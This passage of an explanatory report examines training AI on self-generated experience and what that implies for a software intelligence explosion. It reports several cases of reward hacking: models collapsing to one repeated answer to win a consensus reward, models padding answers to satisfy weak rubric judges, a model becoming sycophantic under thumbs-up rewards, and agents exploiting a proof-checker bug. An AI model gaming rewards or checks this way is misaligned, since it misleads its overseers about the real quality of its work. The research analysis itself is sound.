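Without a checker, a developer can still reward the answer a model gives most often, as R-Zero does. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way, with 32 attempts at each problem. At first it improved about as fast as a copy trained on the correct answers. On a set of about 17,400 contest problems, however, its test scores peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, so all its attempts agreed and earned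 the full reward.

He and colleagues worked out how this develops on a single problem. Let p be the chance that the model gives its majority answer. If a round of training runs to completion, the new chance is

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous model. Take the earlier question about multiples of 6 or 8, and suppose 60% of attempts give the wrong answer, 28. With β at 1, the chance of answering 28 rises to 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. The correct answer, 24, appears nowhere in the formula, so nothing pulls the model back. Actual training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction.

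The researchers also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model became surer of the answer it already favoured, whether or not it was right. Measuring confidence by the total probability of an answer favours very short answers, because each extra token lowers the total. Measuring it by low average uncertainty leads the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. He et al. carefully tuned five rewards for confidence, and even their most stable settings broke down after about 1,000 steps.

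Oddly, training on fewer problems is safer. In runs of 600 steps, majority voting stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and went wrong with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. A habit that affects every answer, such as a liking for a certain number, gains strength from all the problems at once. Whatever the model learns about one problem gets only that problem's share of the training. Ding's theory predicts a collapse when the number of problems exceeds roughly

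N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

Here λ is how strongly the shared habit moves each answer, δ is the size of the random nudge that starts it, and G is larger when the model begins unsure of its answers. Doubling λ cuts the safe number of problems to a quarter. In a small network, removing the part that could move all the answers together prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory predicted individual runs poorly, so it explains the mechanism better than it forecasts when a large model will fail.

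Agreement therefore works for drawing out what a model mostly knows already, over a short run or on a short list of problems. It can't supply endless practice, and it doesn't apply to essays, because no two match.

### Proofs that a model checks itself

Lean can check only proofs written in its own language, but mathematicians mostly write in prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers often declared faulty prose proofs valid, so they had little to learn from. The researchers trained a verifier so that the system could check proofs better than it could write them.

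A model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with small errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A verifier, also a language model, then learned to predict the marks. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's.

The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right mark but justifying it with errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, again on experts' marks, to judge whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself.

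The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. Its reward is

R = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes its flaws, and nothing if the model calls it perfect. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

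As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automated process that ran many analyses of each proof and used further checks to confirm any reported error. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about once in a thousand times. This process did all the marking in the last two rounds of training.

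The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians assessed the final proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own grading.

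This is the most convincing of the substitutes, but proofs have two advantages that other tasks may lack. Experts largely agree on whether a proof is complete, so their marks gave the verifier a clear target. A proof also breaks into steps that a reader can examine one at a time. Even for proofs, 64 analyses by one model aren't really independent. If the model always fails to detect a certain kind of mistake, all 64 analyses will miss it, and training will then favour proofs that contain it.

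### Scoring rubrics and model judges

For open-ended questions, developers often score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for mentioning aspirin. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the fraction of the total points earned, so an answer that meets only the first two criteria gets 0.8.

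Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a judge model grading its answers against rubrics. The judge was a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' decisions but took no part in the training.

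With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Of the criteria this judge had only just begun to credit on medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% at the first measurement and 65% by the end, while the share for the stronger judge stayed between 15% and 21%. So by the end, most of the model's new gains with the weak judge were credit it didn't deserve. The weak judge often accepted an answer that met only one of two requirements or merely mentioned the right topic.

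A better judge can't repair a bad rubric, however. When the three panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, even after training with the stronger judge. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Their ratings on a 7-point scale suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training |
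|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. It is natural to write rubrics this way because an expert can list what a good answer mentions but can't list every possible error. The model learned to fill its answers with anything that might earn credit. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version only once and used a panel of language models for the comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

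Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model doesn't keep practising against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and fixes them before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so they can see when a model begins to exploit each one (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). These methods should make cheating harder, but hiding criteria at random can't add a criterion that nobody thought to include.

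A developer can also ask a judge for a single overall score without a rubric. The judge can then penalise faults that no rubric mentions. But nobody can see exactly what earned the score, and many judges favour long answers, neat formatting or a confident tone. Models quickly learn to exploit such preferences during training, which is why DeepSeek limited its use of preference rewards for R1.

A fixed judge has a second limit, even if nobody can fool it. Once all of a model's answers are too good for the judge to tell apart, they get nearly the same score, and GRPO has no useful differences to learn from.

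### Self-play on open-ended tasks

*G-Zero* avoids a judge altogether. A proposer writes a request, such as planning a trip, together with a hint. A second model answers once without the hint and once with it, and training makes it favour the hinted answer. SPADE also used hints, but it could measure how much a hint raised the solver's score. With no score available, G-Zero measures how much the hint changes the probability of the unhinted answer:

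δ = average over tokens of [log P(token without hint) − log P(token with hint)]

If a typical token has a probability of 50% without the hint and 40% with it, δ is about 0.22. The proposer gets a higher reward for a larger δ, minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The idea is that a useless hint, or any hint on an easy question, would barely change the answer.

The gains were small. After two rounds, the average score on seven tests rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for one 8-billion-weight model and from 42.8 to 43.9 for another. In a test of general conversation, the second model's win rate rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while the first model's fell slightly.

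The weakness of δ is that it can be large even when a hint makes an answer worse, for example by confidently giving a wrong fact. The researchers also suspected that the largest values came from hints that gave the answer away, so they trained only on the half of the pairs with the lower δ. They proved that an idealised version of the method would approach the best possible model, but the proof assumes that hinted answers are usually better, and we don't know whether that holds on tasks that nobody can check.

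*J-Zero* keeps a judge and trains it alongside the proposer and solver. To give the judge new training examples without relying on its own opinions, the researchers use two kinds of comparison where they expect to know the better answer in advance. One pairs the solver's answer with an answer from the proposer, which has practised only setting tasks, and the judge learns to prefer the solver's. The other pairs the solver's ordinary answer with one the solver builds by splitting the task into parts, and the judge learns to prefer the one built from parts.

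For a 4-billion-weight model, the average results were:

| Version | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds, and the version of J-Zero with a fixed judge levelled off after about three. Full J-Zero was still improving after ten. This is good evidence that a judge can limit a model's improvement and that training the judge helps.

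The assumed rankings were often wrong, though. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the answers and preferred the built-up one only 21% of the time in the first round, so the judge was learning many of these comparisons backwards. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80%, once the solver could handle the parts reliably. The solver's advantage over the proposer shrank from 88% to about 66% as the tasks got harder.

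J-Zero also started with a trained judge, an existing reward model that had learned from a large collection of preferences. Language models scored the open-ended tests too, so some of the improvement could come from learning a style that language models rate highly. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, the test of general requests, where the win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. On one set of creative-writing tasks it rose only from 0.9% to 2.2%. A blind comparison by human readers would show how much of the improvement people notice.

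### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton describe "grounded rewards", which are based on measured consequences and need no judge. The reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users can still say when they are unhappy, and the system then changes how it combines the measurements. A small amount of human feedback could therefore direct a large amount of independent learning.

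But even a measurement of real consequences is only a stand-in for what the user wants, and rewarding it can encourage the wrong behavior. A step counter, for example, can count a shaken wrist as walking. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively. The company said afterwards that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers had probably contributed.

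Grounded rewards work best for drugs and batteries, because the measurement is close to what people care about. They are less useful for essays. A publisher can measure sales or reading time, but neither is the same as quality.

Automated laboratories could supply such rewards without a person running the experiments. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried about 350 recipes for 58 target materials in 17 days, and its team reported that it had made 41 of them. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the automated analysis of the X-ray measurements was unreliable. An automated laboratory therefore still needs a good verifier to interpret its measurements.

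The A-Lab's pace also shows how slowly physical experiments produce experience. It made about 20 attempts a day, whereas AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second in its three-day run. One such laboratory would need around 700 years to make as many attempts as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did in training, though a thousand laboratories could do it in under nine months.

More laboratories don't shorten the wait for each result, however. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and at each step it learned from attempts by its latest version. If another system needed as many steps, the waiting alone would take:

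| Source of feedback | Assumed wait for a result | Wait over 10,400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two numbers | 1 second | 3 hours |
| Running software tests | 10 minutes | 72 days |
| Making and testing a material | 1 day | 28 years |
| A one-year trial in patients | 1 year | 10,400 years |

Nobody would train on clinical trials in this way. A system could run larger batches, learn from older results while waiting for new ones, or use a quicker measurement. But the calculation shows how important it is to learn as much as possible from each result outside a simulator.

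A simulator of the body could avoid the wait, but it would face Sutton and Javed's objection that synthetic data is a mistake because the world is so much larger than any simulator. The objection is strong for drugs, because a simulated liver contains only what its makers know or can infer about livers. A system that practises on it for long enough may find molecules that work only because of an error in the simulation, much as a coding model finds gaps in weak tests.

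Synthetic data can still be useful. A chemist might use a rough simulator to reject most of a million molecules, test a hundred of the rest in a laboratory, and use the results to correct the simulator. The simulation makes each real test more informative, but it can't replace the tests. Sutton and Javed's objection also has little force in mathematics, where the proof checker checks proofs directly instead of approximating a real-world test. The objection is best understood as describing a limit on how fast a system can learn new facts about the world, which depends on how many real tests the system can run and how well it chooses them.

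### How well do current models do hard-to-score work?

AI models are improving quickly where a program can check the answer, but they are weaker at work that takes judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the length of task that the leading models could complete in METR's original tests doubled every four months. The updated tests add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

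For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a bad sign for any training method that depends on a model's judgement.

The fastest progress has also come where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. This fits the idea that verifiers drive much of the improvement. But developers also chose to focus on those subjects, so the lack of a verifier may not be the only reason others lag.

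Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65% on average in October 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including newer versions of those two. None met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities.

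An average score can hide such a shortfall, because a report can meet most of the criteria and still miss the main finding. These tasks come from one organisation, so they are a small sample of hard-to-score work, but they are real work rather than exercises written to suit a grader.

Weak judgement would be a serious problem for self-training. If a model acting as its own judge rates its own output above better human work, it will reject the examples it could learn the most from.

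## What does reliance on self-generated experience imply for a software intelligence explosion?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI would do the research that improves AI while the number of chips stayed the same. Once such an AI was better than the people whose data it learned from, much of its new training data would have to come from experience it generated itself. The debate over whether such experience can be enough goes back to AlphaGo Zero.

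### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long debated whether a single AI system could "foom", or improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it because he thought that accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies mattered more than a clever basic design, so no single project could get far ahead. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view.

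DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and its program played better without it. The program's design was also simpler than its predecessor's, and a single laboratory built it. In about two years, computer Go went from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human strength, although no program was redesigning itself. Yudkowsky concluded that AI could gain ability very fast even before it began to do AI research. He granted that Go is a closed system, which makes self-play possible, and that Hanson's side could still argue that the wider world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker would learn slowly.

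Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another of the simple, general tools that have long let computers beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. The debate was about how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Hanson expected such improvement to require a complicated combination of tools, as most useful software does. A single program that relies mainly on one tool is weak evidence either way.

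Language models test the two arguments better because they are broad, and they support parts of both. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit the same pattern, since a very simple standard design with a lot of computation beat more specialised programs. GPT-3's successors have proved famous conjectures. Hanson had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates, which now looks much too long.

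But the developers of these models trained on as much human knowledge as they could get, and they now buy practice environments and expert demonstrations from a market of specialised companies, much as Hanson expected. No developer has left the others far behind. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, cites an estimate that the best openly available models are only four months behind the best closed ones. He suspects that data drives most progress, because competitors can copy data by querying a model but can't copy training tricks that way.

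AlphaGo Zero learned without human data, but it did so in a game with fully specified rules. A software intelligence explosion would require AI systems to learn to do AI research without human data.

### Building data that people can't supply

Forethought investigated whether a data shortage would prevent a software intelligence explosion and doubts that it would. It is least concerned about the quantity of data, because forecasts of an explosion extrapolate improvements in what AI can learn from the same computation and data, and because researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments.

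Improving data quality is harder. Up to the human-quality ceiling, developers can extract good data that already exists in some form by filtering web pages, paying experts to demonstrate their work, or turning real software into practice tasks. Data above that ceiling doesn't exist yet, so AI has to construct it. AI might train on the results of very long thinking, or design a programming task that requires better software than anyone has written. Forethought expects this to work because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build some tasks that they can check but couldn't do themselves.

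New techniques bring a different problem, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs involving it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. An AI with poor experience efficiency can't learn much from a handful of its own papers, so it might match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on the ones it invents. It could write the tutorials and exercises itself, but that takes computation.

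The practice environments would go out of date too. One reader of Epoch AI's newsletter expects developers to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments by the time AI can automate their research. The reader considers the size of that effort a main reason to doubt an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress but argues that progress would still accelerate. In its example, an explosion would otherwise take 4 months to get from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes every step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

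The ceiling could even make progress accelerate more than the past trend suggests. If data has become steadily harder to improve as it approaches human quality, that growing difficulty has already slowed past progress, and it would stop growing once AI passed the ceiling. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because copying what an expert knows and working it out from scratch seem to be different kinds of task.

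### If each level costs more than the last

Forethought's conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same at every level. It fails if the difficulty of generating experience rises fast enough as AI improves, as a small extension of the example can show.

Suppose the first 6 months consist of 4 months of other research and 2 months of producing and checking experience. In the example, AI becomes four times faster at research between the first step and the second. Assume that it also becomes four times faster at producing experience, and that the same speed-up follows every later step. If each level requires q times as much work on experience as the one before, then step n, counting the first as n = 0, takes

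4 · (1/4)^n + 2 · (q/4)^n months

| Work on experience at each new level | First step | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same (q = 1) | 6 months | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Twice as much (q = 2) | 6 months | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Four times as much (q = 4) | 6 months | 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Eight times as much (q = 8) | 6 months | 5 | 8.3 | 16.1 |

The top row is Forethought's example. Progress still accelerates strongly if the work doubles each time. If it quadruples, no step can take less than two months. If it grows eightfold, the second step is a little faster than the first, which could be mistaken for the start of an explosion, but every step after that is slower.

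An increase in the work needed for each level stops acceleration only if that work grows faster than AI's speed at doing it. A fixed wait would also stop acceleration. If every level needed a two-month training run to show whether the new data was any good, faster thinking wouldn't shorten the run.

Nobody has measured q. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, each new task is getting more expensive to solve, and DeepSeek's experts took longer to mark proofs as the proofs improved. But DeepSeek then automated the marking, and improvements of that kind keep q down. The share of research that consists of producing data also matters, because with a larger share, rising data costs limit progress sooner. This is one reason Ho and Whitfill say, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that an explosion would look less likely if most software progress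 turned out to come from better data.

### Practice on a fixed number of chips

Self-generated experience can't run out like a stock of existing data, but every attempt uses computation. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware is fixed, so computation used for practice can't also be used for experiments or training.

Transformer reports guesses that generating data takes about 20% of developers' computation. Suppose a developer triples that to 60%. Experiments and training then have to share 40% instead of 80%, so each gets half as much as before. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate implies that research output depends on its two inputs roughly as

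research output = (computation for experiments)^(2/3) × (researchers' labour)^(1/3)

Halving the computation for experiments would therefore reduce output by 37%. To make up for it, the developer would need four times as much labour, and in a software intelligence explosion that labour is AI running on the same chips.

Models of an explosion summarise such limits in a number called r, the returns to software research. If doubling the research input doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is

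next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

where p is smaller when extra researchers working side by side add less. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after some allowance for limited computation. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 imply about 0.96 when computation grows along with labour. If computation for experiments is fixed, they divide by three, which gives about 0.3. They stress that the data behind all such estimates is poor, and that counting research outside the leading companies might raise them.

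Some algorithmic improvements also work only in larger training runs. Forethought says that software progress might be half as fast if the computation for training stayed constant, which would halve r and could well prevent an explosion. With p at 0.5, for instance, each doubling takes 6% less time than the last if r is 1.2, but 26% more if r is 0.6. Forethought classes this as a shortage of computation rather than data, but the two are hard to separate for a learner that uses computation to make its own data.

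A fixed number of chips can produce more attempts as software becomes more efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train or run a language model of a given ability has been halving about every six months. A developer could use each halving to make twice as many attempts or to finish training runs and experiments in half the time, but not both. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to an explosion. Experience is therefore unlimited only over time, and the supply in any given month depends on how much computation each attempt takes and what else the chips have to do.

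The same qualification applies to a more hopeful view from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines what might slow progress from human-level AI to a system that outperforms large organisations of experts. They leave open how much a shortage of data will matter. If progress comes mainly from scaling up computation and models, they write, data generation may scale at a similar pace, which would make the shortage "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". A model can spend extra computation improving its own answers and then train on the results, much as AlphaZero learned from its search, and simulators can produce more data as computation grows. They note that simpler training on a model's own output has led to plateaus and even to worse models, so the extra computation spent on each answer is essential.

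Their argument assumes that computation keeps growing. They estimate that effective computation, which counts better software as if it were more hardware, rises about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. With hardware fixed, only the gains from better algorithms remain. Experience could then grow about threefold a year at first, and faster only if AI sped up the search for better algorithms.

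### How much of AI research can a program check?

Genewein and colleagues also describe an "Evaluation Problem", which may be more serious than the shortage of data. If AI improves faster than people can build reliable tests for it, the improvement may stall or go in the wrong direction. They cite a simulated conference where AI agents were proving mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the agents. Some others objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

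Parts of AI research are as easy to score as a game. Suppose a new training method brings a small model to the same error with 8 × 10^17 FLOP instead of 10^18. A program can record this 20% reduction in computation without human judgement. A developer could run ten million tests of that size with 1% of the computation in a 10^27 FLOP training run, which would give an AI plenty of practice at designing training methods.

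Checking whether the saving holds in a large model is much more expensive, because a full test requires a full training run. Other work has no clear score at any model size. A new set of practice tasks is good if models trained on it become more useful, which depends on the uses people care about. A choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, and a laboratory makes few such choices, so they provide very little experience to learn from.

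Forethought argues that AI companies have an unusual advantage because the job they want AI to learn is their own. They can watch the AI fail, find out why, and write demonstrations or tests for that weakness. Their experts can help while people are still useful. But Forethought also says there is far less data showing good research judgement than good code.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) is more pessimistic. He argues that an isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would only seem to approach superintelligence, because it would be learning to score well on tests, a skill that wouldn't carry over outside the laboratory. This is a real danger for anything a developer measures by a proxy. His argument is less convincing for training efficiency, where the measured saving is what the developer wants, at least for a model of the size tested.

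Research that is only partly checkable can still speed up, but the uncheckable part soon limits the overall gain. If half the work became 100 times faster and the rest stayed the same, research overall would be only about twice as fast. If nine-tenths of it became 100 times faster, research would be about nine times as fast. The effect of self-generated experience on an intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on how much judgement AI can learn from practising scored tasks.

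### Does an explosion need better learners first?

Patel asks whether AI that learns much less efficiently than people could solve the remaining research problems, including how to learn efficiently. Bigger networks probably won't solve that problem, so AI would have to find a different way to learn. Patel calculates from the Chinchilla rule that even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same error, while people learn from thousands to millions of times less.

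A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that a software intelligence explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI has roughly human experience efficiency. Good researchers have a sense of which experiments are worth running, but it goes out of date as the field moves, and they have to renew it from a few recent results. An AI that needs thousands of examples would always be learning judgement suited to outdated methods.

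Forethought expects acceleration to begin earlier, at about the point it calls AI-human parity. A company reaches parity when its AI alone could make a year's worth of progress as quickly as its human researchers alone. AI could reach parity while still learning inefficiently, because it would be faster, more knowledgeable and far more numerous. In the parts of research where it lacked data, it would compensate by testing constantly and thinking for a very long time, though in practice people would keep doing those parts. Forethought guesses that people and AI together might then supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of research progress, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten).

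This is a good reason to think that AI research could speed up before AI learns as efficiently as people, but a weaker reason to think that it would keep accelerating. Constant testing and long thinking take a lot of computation, the supply of which is fixed, and a year's worth of progress is a short test. An AI could pass that test mostly with techniques it had learned from human writing, then slow down once its own inventions had replaced them. To keep accelerating, it would have to improve its experience efficiency before then.

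If it succeeded, data would also be less of a problem outside the laboratory. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one job, recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, would supply about 300 years of experience. That is very little for today's methods but plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, so Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Reed told Transformer that he expects this to take several years longer. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, the first months of recordings wouldn't be enough, and researchers would still have to work out how to use them.
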